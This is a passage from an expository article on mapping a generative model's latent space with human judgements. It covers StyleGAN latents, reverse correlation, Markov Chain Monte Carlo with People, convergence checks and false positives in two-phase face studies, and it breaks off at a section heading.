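# Mapping a generative model's latent space with human judgements

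## Latent spaces, human concepts and the search problem

Human-in-the-loop sampling is a family of methods for finding out which outputs of a generative model people associate with a concept such as "trustworthy" or "sad". A generative model is a program trained on many examples to produce new images, voices or other stimuli. In a typical experiment, a participant repeatedly sees two generated faces and picks the one that looks more trustworthy. After a few thousand picks, the researchers have a set of faces that shows roughly what the participants had in mind, along with the settings that make the model produce them. Cognitive scientists developed the approach to study mental categories, and some now use an AI model in place of the participant. The three main methods are reverse correlation, which averages the random stimuli that people chose; Markov Chain Monte Carlo with People (MCMCP),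 in which people choose between a current stimulus and a proposed one; and Gibbs Sampling with People (GSP), in which they adjust one dimension at a time with a slider.

### Generators and latent spaces

A generative model uses a generator, a function G that turns a list of numbers z into a stimulus G(z). Every list the generator accepts is a point in its latent space. *A Style-Based Generator Architecture for Generative Adversarial Networks* (Karras, Laine and Aila, 2018) describes StyleGAN, a generator that takes 512 numbers and returns a colour picture of a face, 1,024 pixels on each side. The picture contains about 3.1 million pixel values. A separate input of random noise determines small details, such as where individual hairs fall. If that noise is held fixed, the same 512 numbers always give the same face.

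A search is possible only because the list is short. Random changes to a photograph's pixels mostly add speckle. They almost never alter its content in a meaningful way, as Peterson, Suchow and colleagues (2018) point out in *Capturing human category representations by sampling in deep feature spaces*. A small step in latent space, by contrast, usually leads to another plausible face.

StyleGAN is an old design. Dieleman (2025), in *Generative modelling in latent space*, explains that most current generators of images, sound and video work on a compact grid of latent vectors, laid out like the picture, whereas older models often encoded a whole image as one vector. Researchers who want to search such a model add a few controls to it. Cherep, Maes and Singh (2026), in *Probing Perceptual Priors of MLLMs via Gibbs Sampling with Interpretable Generative Controls*, gave the image model FLUX ten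 sliders for each type of image, each running from 0 to 1. In the search, the ten slider settings are the latent point, and the rest of the system is part of G.

A latent coordinate has no inherent human meaning. Ordinary training only pushes the outputs towards resembling the examples, so nothing in it assigns a concept such as age to a particular coordinate. Suppose a generator had two coordinates that happened to control age and smiling, both drawn from the same bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution. Plotted, the points form a round cloud. If the axes are turned by 45 degrees, the cloud looks the same, but each new axis changes age and smile together. A generator built on the turned axes would produce the same faces equally often, so nobody could tell from the faces which axes are the right ones. *DSReg* (2026) states more generally that a rotation of a Gaussian latent space can mix all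 the variables, and that no test of their distribution will detect it.

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved more generally that any latent distribution with two or more independent coordinates can be scrambled in infinitely many ways so that every new coordinate depends on every old one while the distribution of images stays the same. *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (2026) shows that the coordinates can still be recovered if they are independent, at most one of them is Gaussian, and the mapping from latents to data obeys a further restriction. This result is of little help with StyleGAN-type face generators, which usually draw all their coordinates from Gaussians.

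Some directions in a trained generator's latent space look meaningful, but they rarely change only one attribute. StyleGAN converts its 512 input numbers into a second set of 512, and *Interpreting the Latent Space of GANs for Semantic Face Editing* (2019) reports that this second space separates attributes better than the first. Even in the second space, the direction that makes a face older also adds glasses. Gaps in the training pictures can also tie attributes together. Karras and colleagues explain that if the pictures include no long-haired men, the input space has to bend so that no point produces one, and a straight line through the bent region then changes two attributes at once.

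### Two definitions of a concept

Call the concept that participants have to apply, such as "trustworthy", the criterion, C, and whoever applies it the judge. Psychologists have mostly treated a concept as a probability distribution over stimuli, and Sanborn and Griffiths note in *Markov Chain Monte Carlo with People* that almost all formal models of human categorization can be read this way. In a latent space, the concept becomes p(z|C), the probability of the point z given that the stimulus is a case of C. This is different from the probability that a judge would label the stimulus G(z) a C. For example, a judge choosing between giraffe, horse, cat and dog would surely label a drawing of an animal with a neck three times as long as any real giraffe's a giraffe, but the probability of that drawing given "giraffe" is very low.

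The definition suits giraffes better than it suits pleasantness. Chords are more or less pleasant, and there is no class of pleasant chords from which a given chord might have come. Harrison, Adolfi and colleagues (2020), in *Gibbs Sampling with People*, therefore start from a utility ℓ(z), a number for how well the stimulus fits the criterion in the judge's eyes. On each occasion noise shifts that number a little, and the judge picks whichever stimulus comes out highest. The noise may come from the senses or from wavering thought, or from differences between people when several of them take turns. Under a standard assumption about its shape, MCMCP and GSP both draw latent points from the distribution

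π(z) ∝ exp(γ ℓ(z)),

where ∝ means "proportional to" and γ is the choice sharpness, which measures how strictly choices follow utility. The estimate of this distribution for one criterion is the map.

If the utility is the logarithm of p(z|C), the map is p(z|C) raised to the power γ. The two definitions then agree when γ is 1, because the map is the concept's distribution. For pleasantness, the map is only a distribution that favours points of high utility. Sanborn and Griffiths show that changing γ leaves the peaks in place but alters the variances. Since γ is seldom known, a map is a better guide to where a concept peaks than to how widely it spreads.

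A psychologist might use a map to learn what people mean by "trustworthy". Someone who builds or audits the generator might use it to find where in the latent space the faces that people find trustworthy lie, perhaps to produce more of them. The same experiment serves both purposes, but its results can make it hard to separate people's concepts from correlations in the generator. If the faces in a map for "intelligent" tend to have glasses, participants may link glasses with intelligence, or they may have wanted an older face and StyleGAN tends to generate older faces with glasses.

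### Why rating a fixed set fails

The obvious way to make a map, having people rate a set of stimuli chosen in advance, is practical only when there are few dimensions. Colour has three, so ten levels on each make 1,000 colours. Ten levels on each of ten dimensions make ten billion stimuli, which would take one person about 317 years to rate at one per second without sleep. Five levels per dimension would still make 9.8 million, and ten dimensions is already far fewer than StyleGAN's 512.

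A huge grid would matter less if the concept filled much of it, since a modest random sample would then contain plenty of examples. *Uncovering mental representations with Markov chain Monte Carlo* (Sanborn, Griffiths and Shiffrin, 2010) provides the best measurement of this. Eight participants searched for giraffes, horses, cats and dogs in a space of stick-figure animals with nine adjustable parameters, such as neck length and tail angle. The researchers then computed the volume of the smallest convex shape containing each participant's samples of each animal. On average, giraffes took up 0.00004 of the space and dogs 0.00002, so a figure drawn at random would be a giraffe about once in 25,000 tries. The true shares are probably larger, because a shape drawn around a limited number of points in nine dimensions misses part of the region they came from. The smallest box containing all the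 animals filled 99% of the space, so the shares were not small merely because the space was too large.

Researchers can instead narrow the set by hand, using what they already know or suspect. For example, because slow melodies tend to sound sad, they might compose slow and fast ones and compare them. Harrison and colleagues object that this depends heavily on prior knowledge and is a poor way to discover anything unexpected. Cherep and colleagues call any fixed set "a bet" that the interesting regions lie inside it. Such a bet can go wrong. An earlier study of the stick figures had restricted the parameters to ranges that yielded a higher proportion of animal-like figures. When Sanborn and colleagues let participants explore a space about 3,800 times larger, only 0.4% of their samples fell inside the old ranges. When eighty other people compared the average animals from the two procedures,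 99% preferred the giraffe from the larger space, 73% the horse and 69% the dog, but only 25% the cat. Participants also answered a different question in each procedure, so the ranges may not fully explain these results.

The count of ten billion is an argument against grids, but not against every fixed set of stimuli. If utility rose linearly along each axis, a simple regression on judgements of a few hundred random faces would recover it. Varying one axis at a time from a single starting face takes only a hundred stimuli, but gives no information about combinations of axes. These smaller sets all depend on an assumption about the shape of the concept, and in an unfamiliar latent space there is little evidence to support one.

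In adaptive methods, each answer influences what appears next, so the stimuli drift towards the region that fits the criterion. This has drawbacks. A laboratory can render thousands of random stimuli beforehand, but Peterson and colleagues had to run their generators during the experiment. Successive stimuli also resemble one another, so a thousand of them provide less information than a thousand independent draws. And a search that has found one good region may never find a second.

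### Sampling by comparison

Nobody can write p(z|C) down, and people can't state the probability of a particular face given "trustworthy", but they can compare two faces. If a judge with γ equal to 1 prefers one face to another three times out of four, the first has three times the probability of the second. Sanborn and colleagues build on Markov chain Monte Carlo, a family of algorithms from statistical physics that need only such ratios. A Markov chain is a sequence in which each item depends only on the one just before it.

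In a simple example, a judge compares three versions of one face by how trustworthy they look: no smile, a slight smile and a broad grin. The judge picks the slight smile over either of the others three times in four, and chooses evenly between those two. The search starts with the broad grin. In each round, the computer proposes one of the other two faces at random, the judge chooses between it and the current face, and the winner becomes the current face. The chance of each face being the current one changes as follows.

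| Rounds completed | No smile | Slight smile | Broad grin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| 1 | 25% | 37.5% | 37.5% |
| 2 | 23.4% | 51.6% | 25% |
| 3 | 21.5% | 56.8% | 21.7% |
| 5 | 20.2% | 59.6% | 20.2% |
| Many | 20% | 60% | 20% |

The last row is the stationary distribution. The chain reaches these proportions from any starting face, and further rounds leave them unchanged. The probabilities are in the ratio 1 to 3 to 1, the same as in the judge's choices, although the judge never stated a probability. A sharper judge, with γ equal to 2, would pick the slight smile nine times in ten, and the last row would be 9%, 82% and 9%. With three faces, a simple tally of choices would work just as well. In a space of ten billion, the chain has the advantage of spending most of its time among the good candidates, provided that it can get from any point to any other.

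The early rounds still reflect the starting face, so researchers discard them as burn-in. How many to discard is a matter of judgement. Sanborn and Griffiths taught people a category of fish defined by height alone and ran three chains per person from widely spaced starting heights. For most people about 20 trials passed before the chains first crossed, so the researchers dropped those and kept the remaining 60 from each chain. They excluded eight of the fifty participants because their chains never crossed. In the nine-parameter animal study Sanborn and colleagues dropped the first 250 trials of each chain, roughly half of an average chain. That is close to the even split that Margossian and Gelman (2023) recommend as a starting point in *For how many iterations should we run Markov chain Monte Carlo?*

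Running several chains from different starts also allows a numerical check called R-hat. *Flexible and efficient Bayesian pharmacometrics modeling using Stan and Torsten, Part I* (2021) describes it intuitively as the total variance across all the chains divided by the average variance within one chain, though the usual statistic is the square root of such a ratio. If all the chains cover the same region, R-hat is close to 1. If half of them stay near 0.2 on some slider and half near 0.8, each with a standard deviation of 0.1, R-hat is a little above 3. Vehtari and colleagues developed an improved version in *Rank-normalization, folding, and localization* (2019), and statisticians now commonly want a value below 1.01.

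Real maps often don't meet that standard. Cherep and colleagues ran ten chains of 2,000 trials for every combination of AI judge and criterion. On art images, the median R-hat was 1.03 with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the judge and 1.56 with Gemini 3 Flash. Gemini's worst slider reached 3.20, so its chains had clearly not converged on the same map. Even a value near 1 doesn't guarantee an accurate map, because all the chains may share the same bias or have missed the same region.

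Chains built from human judgements are often too short for R-hat to be a useful check of convergence. Margossian and Gelman computed R-hat five times from just 40 draws, using chains they knew had nearly converged, and got values from 0.95 to 1.22. Harrison and colleagues' face experiment had three chains of 50 steps for each adjective, and they asked 179 other people to rate the faces to judge whether the chains had converged.

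## Reverse correlation, or averaging choices among random samples

Reverse correlation is the oldest of the three methods. The computer draws every stimulus at random, regardless of the judge's earlier answers, so there is no chain to check for convergence. The researcher then averages the stimuli the judge chose. Psychologists call this average a classification image and treat it as an approximate picture of the judge's idea of, for example, a male or a trustworthy face.

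### The procedure

In the classic design, a judge has to tell two images apart, such as a male face and a female face. On each trial, the computer picks one of the two and adds a new pattern of random noise, and the judge says which face it is. The judge is usually right, but sometimes answers "male" when shown the female face. If the noise tends to darken the jaw on those trials, the judge is probably using the jaw to decide.

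The researcher sorts the noise patterns into four groups by true face and answer, averages each group, and computes

c = (n_AA + n_BA) − (n_AB + n_BB),

where n_XY is the average noise on trials with true face X and answer Y. Vondrick, Pirsiavash and colleagues (2014), in *Learning visual biases from human imagination*, describe this as the most common way to estimate the judge's template, c. The template is positive wherever extra brightness pushed the judge towards "male" and negative wherever it pushed the judge towards "female". The same formula can be written as (n_AA − n_AB) + (n_BA − n_BB). Inside each bracket the true face is the same, so the real differences between the two faces can't leak into the template.

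If there is only one underlying image, or none, a single bracket remains and the formula shrinks to

c = μ_A − μ_B,

the mean of the chosen stimuli minus the mean of the rejected ones. This version also works on latent points. The researcher draws z at random, shows the judge G(z), asks whether it looks trustworthy, and subtracts the average rejected point from the average chosen point.

Social psychologists mostly use a variant with two pictures per trial. *Introducing the brief reverse correlation* (Schmitz, Rougier and Yzerbyt, 2024) describes it in detail. The computer makes both pictures from the same base face, adding a noise pattern to one and subtracting it from the other, so the two are equally far from the base face and only the noise can explain the choice. Because the rejected noise is the exact negative of the chosen noise, researchers only need to average the chosen patterns.

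### What the average estimates

Suppose the latent coordinates are independent and Gaussian, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Let p(z) be the probability that the judge says yes to G(z), and P the overall share of yes answers. A stimulus enters the chosen average in proportion to p(z), so

μ_A = E[z p(z)] / P and μ_B = E[z (1 − p(z))] / (1 − P),

where E means the average over everything the computer might draw. Because z itself averages zero, the numerator of μ_B is −E[z p(z)]. Subtracting gives

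c = E[z p(z)] / (P(1 − P)).

Because z is Gaussian, the template equals the average slope of the choice probability p(z), multiplied by a constant. This follows from Stein's lemma. The derivative of the Gaussian density is −z times the density, so integrating by parts turns E[z p(z)] into E[∇p(z)], where ∇p(z) is how fast the chance of a yes rises as each coordinate increases.

If the judge's utility is linear, ℓ(z) = w·z, where w lists the weight on each coordinate, then p(z) depends only on w·z. Its slope points along w everywhere, so the average slope does too, and the template is proportional to w. A noisier judge produces a shorter template in the same direction. Utility is linear if, for instance, the stimuli that fit the concept and those that don't form two Gaussian clouds of the same shape. Peterson and colleagues point out that the template then agrees with the rule that assigns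 each stimulus to the category with the nearer mean.

Suppose a generator has two coordinates, smile and age, and a judge's utility for "trustworthy" is 0.8 × smile − 0.6 × age. The table shows the template that a very long experiment would produce for this judge at three levels of noise, and for another judge with a different kind of preference.

| When the judge says yes | Smile | Age |
|---|---|---|
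| Whenever the utility is above zero | 1.28 | −0.96 |
| The same, after a random error with standard deviation 1 | 0.90 | −0.68 |
| The same, after a random error with standard deviation 3 | 0.40 | −0.30 |
| Whenever the smile is within one standard deviation of the average | 0 | 0 |

The top three templates all recover the 4 to −3 ratio of the weights. The template in the bottom row is empty, although that judge clearly prefers moderate smiles. The chance of a yes rises as a weak smile strengthens and falls as it becomes a grin, and the two slopes cancel. Preferences about combinations of coordinates can cancel in the same way.

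The result also depends on how the stimuli vary. Suppose older faces in the stimulus set tend to smile more, with a correlation of 0.5, and the judge looks only at the smile. The template then points half as strongly towards age as towards smile, because the smiling faces that the judge chose also tended to be older. If the stimuli are Gaussian and vary enough in every direction, a researcher can undo this by multiplying the template by the inverse of the stimuli's covariance matrix.

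### From pixels to features

Schmitz and colleagues trace the method to work on signal detection by Ahumada and Lovell in 1971. In its purest visual form, the judge sees only noise. Gosselin and Schyns recovered an image of the letter S this way, but Albohn, Uddenberg and Todorov (2022), in *A data-driven, hyper-realistic method for visualizing individual mental representations of faces*, note that such studies usually needed thousands of trials from each participant. In 2004, Mangini and Biederman instead laid the noise over a blurred base face, and Dotsch and colleagues brought a similar design to social psychology in 2008. Using a base face reduced the number of trials needed to several hundred.

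*Implementation-Independent Representation for Deep Convolutional Neural Networks and Humans in Processing Faces* describes a typical way to make the noise used in these studies. For a picture of 512 by 512 pixels, it adds together patches of wavy stripes at five scales, from one patch that covers the whole picture to 256 small ones. Unlike pixel-by-pixel speckle, the resulting pattern can bend a mouth or shade a whole cheek.

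These blurry averages do contain information about real mental images. *The Self in the Mind's Eye* used reverse correlation to make portraits of how 116 adults saw themselves. The face portraits resembled the participants' actual faces, and people with higher social self-esteem produced more accurate ones. This is an unusually good test because researchers seldom have a real object to compare with a classification image.

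A base face also limits what the method can find, since the result is always a modified version of it. Without one, pixel noise works only for very simple categories, even when the judge never gets tired. *White Noise Analysis of Neural Networks* (2019) fed a million noise images, each 28 pixels square, to a neural network that recognised handwritten digits with 99.2% accuracy. The averages looked like digits. The same approach on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs of animals and vehicles, produced averages that did not resemble the categories. The derivation above suggests a reason. A handwritten 3 has roughly the same dark pixels every time, whereas a dog may be black or white and may face either way, so the slope at any one pixel averages to almost zero.

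Vondrick and colleagues solved this by adding the noise to a different description of the image. They used two feature spaces from computer vision, HOG, which is a hand-designed summary of the edges in each part of a picture, and a late layer of a neural network trained to classify photographs. They drew 150,000 random points, used an algorithm to convert each one back into an image, and asked online workers whether they could see a car, a television or some other object. All the images were noise, so every yes was a mistake. The workers earned ten cents per hundred images, so one pass through the whole set would cost $150.

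The average of the "cars" showed a vehicle-like shape on a dark road under a lighter sky. The researchers then used the templates to search real photographs and scored each one by average precision, which is high if pictures containing the object come near the top of the ranking. In the neural network's feature space, the television template scored 23.8, against 2.6 for chance, and the fire hydrant template 5.9 against 0.3. The bottle template scored only 6.0 against 4.5, apparently because it was biased toward blue. When workers looked for sports balls, the template from India was red and the American one was orange or brown. Vondrick and colleagues conjecture that this reflects cricket balls in India and basketballs or American footballs in the United States.

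The experiment did not remove every influence of the training data. The neural network had learned from labelled photographs, so its features already favoured distinctions that matter for recognising objects. HOG was not trained on labelled photographs, but its templates also did well on some categories, so the network is unlikely to have supplied all of the structure.

### Photorealistic faces

With a generator such as StyleGAN, researchers can add the noise directly in the latent space, and every stimulus looks like a photograph. Albohn and colleagues began with 2,484 photographs of real people with neutral expressions and found the latent point that best reproduced each one. In their version of the generator, a point is an 18 by 512 table of numbers. They used real faces because StyleGAN's random faces smile too often, and in their tests, using too many smiling faces as stimuli also led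 to too much smiling in the classification images.

To make each of 300 stimuli, the researchers averaged the latent points of ten randomly chosen faces and added a little Gaussian noise. Each participant sorted all 300 into "trustworthy", "untrustworthy" and "neither", or into "masculine", "feminine" and "neither". The participant's template was the average of one category minus the average of its opposite. The researchers visualized it by starting from the average "neither" face and adding the template, scaled by multipliers from −8 to 8. They recommend a multiplier of at least 4 in either direction, since smaller ones hardly change the face.

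Eleven people took part, but one called every face trustworthy and was excluded, leaving five in each condition. The trustworthy faces generally looked happier and more feminine than the untrustworthy ones, but their apparent age and sex varied a lot between participants. At the two ends of the scale, the latent points of different participants correlated at 0.53 and 0.54 for trustworthiness and at 0.82 and 0.84 for masculinity. Albohn and colleagues conclude that people share an idea of masculinity more than an idea of trustworthiness. That fits their separate analysis of ratings, but five people per condition is very few. If people judged trustworthiness less consistently than masculinity, random error would also lower the correlations for trustworthiness, even if everyone had the same idea of it.

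Another result is harder to interpret. The faces predicted to look most trustworthy had toothy smiles, although every face the participants sorted was supposed to be neutral. Perhaps people respond to a faint resemblance to a smile, and multiplying the template exaggerates it. But the participants never judged a smiling face in this experiment, so the toothy smile is a linear extrapolation that may not hold that far from the data. Someone who finds a slight smile trustworthy and a broad grin suspicious could produce the same picture.

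Researchers have since applied the method to diffusion models, which generate an image by removing noise in many steps. *深層心理の鏡* (Wei, 2024), an undergraduate research report from Osaka University, describes a study in which 50 students rated the beauty of generated faces from 0 to 100, in sets of 600. The sets covered male and female faces in photographic and anime styles. Wei weighted each latent point by its rating instead of splitting the faces into two groups. This weighting estimates the average slope of the rating. The student then saw one more face, generated from the result, without being told what it was.

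The students rated these personalised faces 2.35 standard deviations above their own averages. In a comparison using StyleGAN and only female faces, the figure was 0.66. Wei attributes StyleGAN's weaker result partly to the shape of its latent space. Averaging reliably finds the right direction only if the stimuli centre on zero and spread equally in all directions, and Wei checked that the diffusion model's latent points roughly did so. But the two generators also differ in image quality and training, so the gap could have other causes. The approach is not limited to faces. Naito, in *2022 Fiscal Year Final Research Report*, describes using StyleGAN and attractiveness ratings to visualise an ideal bedroom.

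### What random sampling costs

Random sampling is convenient because all the images can be made in advance, which let Vondrick and colleagues use a slow algorithm to prepare theirs. Every participant can see the same stimuli, many can work at the same time, and one careless participant doesn't send the others to the wrong part of the space. The random error also keeps shrinking with more trials. If the judge says yes about half the time, the error in each coordinate of the template is roughly 2/√N after N trials.

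The error occurs in every coordinate, which is a problem when there are many. In the two-dimensional example, 300 trials leave an error of about 0.12 on each number, which is small next to 1.28 and −0.96. With 512 coordinates, the same small errors add up to an error vector of length 2.6, while the true template of a perfectly consistent judge has length 1.6. The estimated template would then be about 59 degrees away from the true one, where 90 degrees means no relation. Reducing the angle to 22 degrees would take 5,000 trials. For the noisiest judge in the table, the angle after 300 trials would be 79 degrees.

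Experience with pixel noise is similar. In *Novel Tailored Noise Accelerates Reverse Correlation Experiments*, Duwell and Greenberg say that an interpretable image usually requires 5,000 to 10,000 trials, and they try to reduce that number by matching the fineness of the noise to that of the base image. Albohn and colleagues probably needed fewer trials than 512 independent coordinates would require, because their stimuli were averages of real faces, which vary mostly in the ways that faces do. But a bad estimate is harder to notice when the images are photorealistic, because StyleGAN can turn a largely random direction into a convincing face, while a bad estimate from pixel noise looks like a bad picture.

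Many trials also provide almost no information. A random stick figure was a giraffe about once in 25,000 tries, so in 300 trials with two random figures each, there is only a 2.4% chance that a giraffe appears at all. The judge keeps choosing between two figures that look nothing like a giraffe, and the answers are close to random. Peterson and colleagues saw something similar with photographs of objects and scenes. They ran about 4,160 trials for each of ten categories and used the averages to sort real photographs into five categories at a time. They classified 30% of the photographs correctly in one group of categories and 26% in the other, compared with 20% for guessing. MCMCP did better with the same number of trials.

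Even a good average of the chosen faces looks bland, because it is very nearly the average face. For a perfectly consistent judge, it lies only 0.8 standard deviations from the centre of the latent space, or 0.56 if the judge picks the better of two independent random faces. A typical random face in 512 dimensions is about 22.6 standard deviations from the centre. In Peterson and colleagues' test with four kinds of faces, the mean "happy" face barely showed its teeth. Researchers can exaggerate the template, as Albohn and colleagues did, but then they again depend on the straight-line assumption.

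### False positives in two-phase studies

In much of the research with noisy faces, one group of people, the producers, makes the classification images, and a new group then rates them. Schmitz and colleagues give the example of Dotsch and colleagues' 2008 study, which produced an average "Moroccan" face for each of three groups of participants, with low, moderate and high prejudice. The more prejudiced the group, the more criminal-looking and less trustworthy independent raters found its face.

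This design can produce false positives when many people rate averages made from few images. Suppose prejudice has no effect. Two groups of 25 producers make images, and the trustworthiness of individual images varies with a standard deviation of 1 point. If each group's average image is as trustworthy as its members' images are on average, the two averages will still differ by chance, typically by about 0.28 points. If 100 people then rate both averages, and each person's difference score has a random error of 1 point, the mean difference has a standard error of 0.1, so a chance difference of 0.28 looks highly significant. A test that should give a false positive 5% of the time would give one about 51% of the time. Recruiting 400 raters would raise that to about 73%, because they would measure the same chance difference more precisely.

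Cone and colleagues (2020), in *Type I Error Is Inflated in the Two-Phase Reverse Correlation Procedure*, identified this problem in the literature. They estimated that it might affect about 66% of past studies, according to Schmitz and colleagues. An affected study may still have found a real difference, but its p-value is poor evidence for one.

Cone and colleagues recommend making a separate image for each producer and having people rate each one. The analysis can then treat both producers and raters as samples from larger populations, so a difference counts only if it is large compared with the variation among producers. But individual images are much noisier than group averages. Researchers usually ask each person to complete 300 to 1,000 trials, and people get bored.

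One safeguard is infoVal, a score Brinkman and colleagues developed to measure how far an image differs from what random answers would produce. A value above 1.96 counts as meaningful. In Schmitz and colleagues' first experiment, 22 people each completed 360 ordinary two-picture trials, choosing the more Chinese-looking face. Their average infoVal was 1.54, so a typical individual image was not clearly distinguishable from one produced by random answers, even though the researchers had picked the category because they expected people to agree on it.

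Schmitz and colleagues' own remedy is to show 12 or 20 noisy faces at a time. If half of the 12 are the opposites of the other half, a perfectly consistent judge's pick lies about 1.65 standard deviations along the template, compared with 0.8 for a single pair. The gain is smaller for real judges because they have more faces to compare. With the total number of faces fixed at 720, the larger displays gave images of about the same quality as pairs did, in 5.7 minutes instead of 10.8. In a second experiment, 300 people produced images and 252 others rated them. When the formats had equal time, individual images from the larger displays scored 2.81 for looking Chinese, compared with 2.28 for those from pairs. The improvement is useful but modest. *Improving reverse correlation analysis of faces* notes that checks on the reliability and validity of such images are still rare.

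In latent space, each person's template is a list of numbers, so researchers can analyse it without raters. Munupatrula, Albohn and colleagues (2026), in *Hyper-realistic reverse correlation of mental illness representations*, had 420 people read about one of four mental illnesses and judge whether each of 300 synthetic faces looked as if the person had it. They then measured the angles between the resulting templates and known directions for traits such as health and dominance. For all four illnesses, the templates pointed away from health, trustworthiness and attractiveness and towards masculinity. The template for post-traumatic stress disorder also pointed towards darker skin. Contrary to the researchers' expectations, participants' scores on a scale of stigmatizing beliefs were not systematically related to their templates. Stigma may not shape these images, but with only 300 judgements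 per person, random error in the templates could also hide a weak relation.

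## Markov Chain Monte Carlo with People, or choosing between two samples

MCMCP replaces the independent random stimuli of reverse correlation with a chain. The judge repeatedly chooses between the current stimulus and a proposed one, without knowing which is which. The chain eventually samples the judge's concept only if the computer's proposals and the judge's choices are both made in the right way.

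### From choices to samples

Call the current point z and the proposed point z\*. The computer draws z\* from a proposal distribution q(z\*|z), usually a Gaussian centred on z. The proposals must be symmetric, meaning that the computer is as likely to propose z\* from z as z from z\*. The judge must then accept the proposal with probability

A(z\*; z) = π(z\*) / (π(z\*) + π(z)),

where π is the distribution the researcher wants to sample. Statisticians call this the Barker acceptance function, after a 1965 paper on simulating plasma. Psychologists know the same formula as the Luce choice rule, an old model of how people choose between two options. Sanborn and Griffiths built MCMCP on this coincidence.

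One line of algebra shows why the chain works. Its rate of moving from z to z\* is

π(z) q(z\*|z) A(z\*; z) = q(z\*|z) π(z) π(z\*) / (π(z) + π(z\*)).

Swapping z and z\* leaves the right-hand side unchanged, so a chain that follows π moves from z to z\* exactly as often as it moves back. This condition, called detailed balance, makes π the chain's stationary distribution.

Barker's rule gives the choice probabilities in the earlier example of three smiles. A face three times as probable as the other has a 3/(3 + 1) = 0.75 chance of being chosen. Setting γ to 2 squares the ratio, which raises the chance to 9/(9 + 1) = 0.9. Computer simulations more often use the Metropolis rule, which always accepts a more probable sample and usually explores faster. But people sometimes reject the more probable of two faces, so Barker's rule describes their choices better.

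Proposals can easily lose their symmetry at the edges of a bounded space. If the computer redraws each proposal that falls outside until it lands inside, it becomes likelier to propose a given interior point from the edge than the reverse. With short steps, a point on an edge would then get about half the visits it should. Sanborn and colleagues instead automatically rejected each outside proposal and recorded the current point again. This happened to about 36% of proposals in their animal study and took no human time. Peterson and colleagues wrapped the space around, so that on a coordinate running from −1 to 1, a proposal of 1.2 became −0.8.

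### Why people might choose this way

One justification treats the judge as a Bayesian. Suppose the judge believes that one of the two stimuli comes from the category C and the other from some alternative source with distribution g. If neither is favoured in advance, the probability that z\* is the category member is

p(z\*|C) g(z) / (p(z\*|C) g(z) + p(z|C) g(z\*)).

When g(z) and g(z\*) are about equal, which is plausible if the two stimuli are similar, they cancel and leave Barker's rule with π(z) = p(z|C). But the formula only gives the judge's degree of belief, and someone who wanted to be right as often as possible would always pick the more likely stimulus. For the chain to work, a judge who is 75% sure of a stimulus must pick it only 75% of the time. Psychologists call this probability matching and often observe it, although motivated people tend to be more consistent.

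If g does not cancel, the chain samples from p(z|C)/g(z) instead, which favours category members that would be unusual in other categories. A judge who assumes the other stick figure is an ordinary four-legged animal should give extra weight to a very long neck, so the map of "giraffe" would shift towards caricature. The risk is greater when the computer proposes points far from the current one, because g is then more likely to differ between the two.

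The other justification starts from the noisy utility ℓ(z), so it also covers criteria such as pleasantness. If the errors that noise adds to the two utilities are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve that often describes the largest of many random values, the difference between two errors has a logistic distribution. The judge then accepts the proposal with probability

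1 / (1 + exp(−γ(ℓ(z\*) − ℓ(z)))) = exp(γℓ(z\*)) / (exp(γℓ(z\*)) + exp(γℓ(z))),

which is Barker's rule with π(z) ∝ exp(γℓ(z)). The larger the errors, the smaller γ is. The Gumbel shape is mainly a mathematical convenience. Ordinary Gaussian errors give nearly the same probabilities for close decisions, but fewer upsets when one stimulus is much better. None of this requires a human judge, and some researchers have put language models in the role.

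Neither argument fixes the value of γ. If a concept is Gaussian with standard deviation σ, the chain recovers a standard deviation of σ/√γ, so a γ of 4 halves every spread and a γ of one half makes every spread 41% larger. All the dimensions change by the same factor, so the researcher can still tell which ones vary most. A perfectly consistent judge would be a worse problem, because the chain would only move to better stimuli, stop at the nearest peak and reveal nothing about the spread. MCMCP therefore depends on people being somewhat inconsistent.

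### A concept with a known answer

In the fish experiment, Sanborn and Griffiths tested the method on a concept whose true distribution they knew. Participants learned to tell drawings of farm fish from drawings of ocean fish by their height. The heights of the ocean fish were spread evenly between 2.63 and 5.76 centimetres. The heights of the farm fish followed a bell curve with a mean of 3.66 or 4.72 centimetres and a standard deviation of 0.13 or 0.31 centimetres, which made four groups of participants. Between further blocks of training, participants saw two fish and picked the one they thought was from the farm. Neither fish was actually from the farm, because one was the current state of a chain and the other was a proposal.

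The analysis included forty of the fifty people recruited. It excluded the eight people whose chains never crossed, one who did not finish, and one whose chain ran into the edge of the range. The average heights in the remaining chains matched the averages people had learned well. People who had learned the more variable category also produced more variable samples, but that difference only just reached significance, and the spreads were generally too wide. Because the analysis excluded people whose chains failed to converge, the experiment is better evidence of what a converged chain contains than of how often chains converge.

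The excess spread could come from a γ below 1 or from errors in perceiving the fish. Sanborn and colleagues lean towards perceptual error, because participants in a companion experiment learned a category with a standard deviation of 3.9 millimetres and reproduced it correctly. Perceptual error affects narrow categories most. An error of 1.5 millimetres would turn true spreads of 1.3, 3.1 and 3.9 millimetres into about 2.0, 3.4 and 4.2.

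The companion experiment also compared three questions: which fish came from the farm, which was a better example of a farm fish, and which was more likely to have come from the farm. For each question, the means and spreads did not differ significantly from the taught values, but with about a dozen people per question, the test could have missed small differences.

In a pilot study, the researchers gave all the training at the start, and one participant's chains converged and then drifted together. Unless this was chance, the participant's idea of a farm fish was changing during the measurement. Comparing the chains can't detect such drift, because the chains stay close together as they move. The researchers could refresh people's memory of the fish by mixing training with testing, but there is no equivalent for a concept like "trustworthy". Drift would also be much harder to spot in a space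 with many dimensions.

### Animals in nine dimensions

The 2007 paper also showed one person's chains for giraffes, horses, cats and dogs, using the nine-parameter stick figures. Sanborn and colleagues later reported the full study of eight people. Each participant made 999 choices per animal, divided among three chains, and then labelled 1,000 random figures. The tasks took each person between five and seven and a half hours. For each proposal, the computer changed all nine parameters at once by random amounts, with a standard deviation of 7% of each parameter's range.

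The average figures tended to look like the right animals. Neck length and neck angle set the giraffes apart, horses had the longest heads, and cats had the longest tails and the shortest heads. The samples also showed how the categories overlap, which a single average image can't do. The region that contained 95% of a typical participant's cat distribution included 14% of that person's dog samples, while the corresponding dog region included only 4% of the cat samples.

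The researchers then used each person's samples to predict how the same person had labelled the random figures. The predictions were right 32% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. That is poor, but the random figures came from the older, restricted parameter ranges. The chains had hardly visited those ranges, so the predictions relied on the tails of Gaussians fitted to samples from elsewhere.

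### MCMCP against reverse correlation

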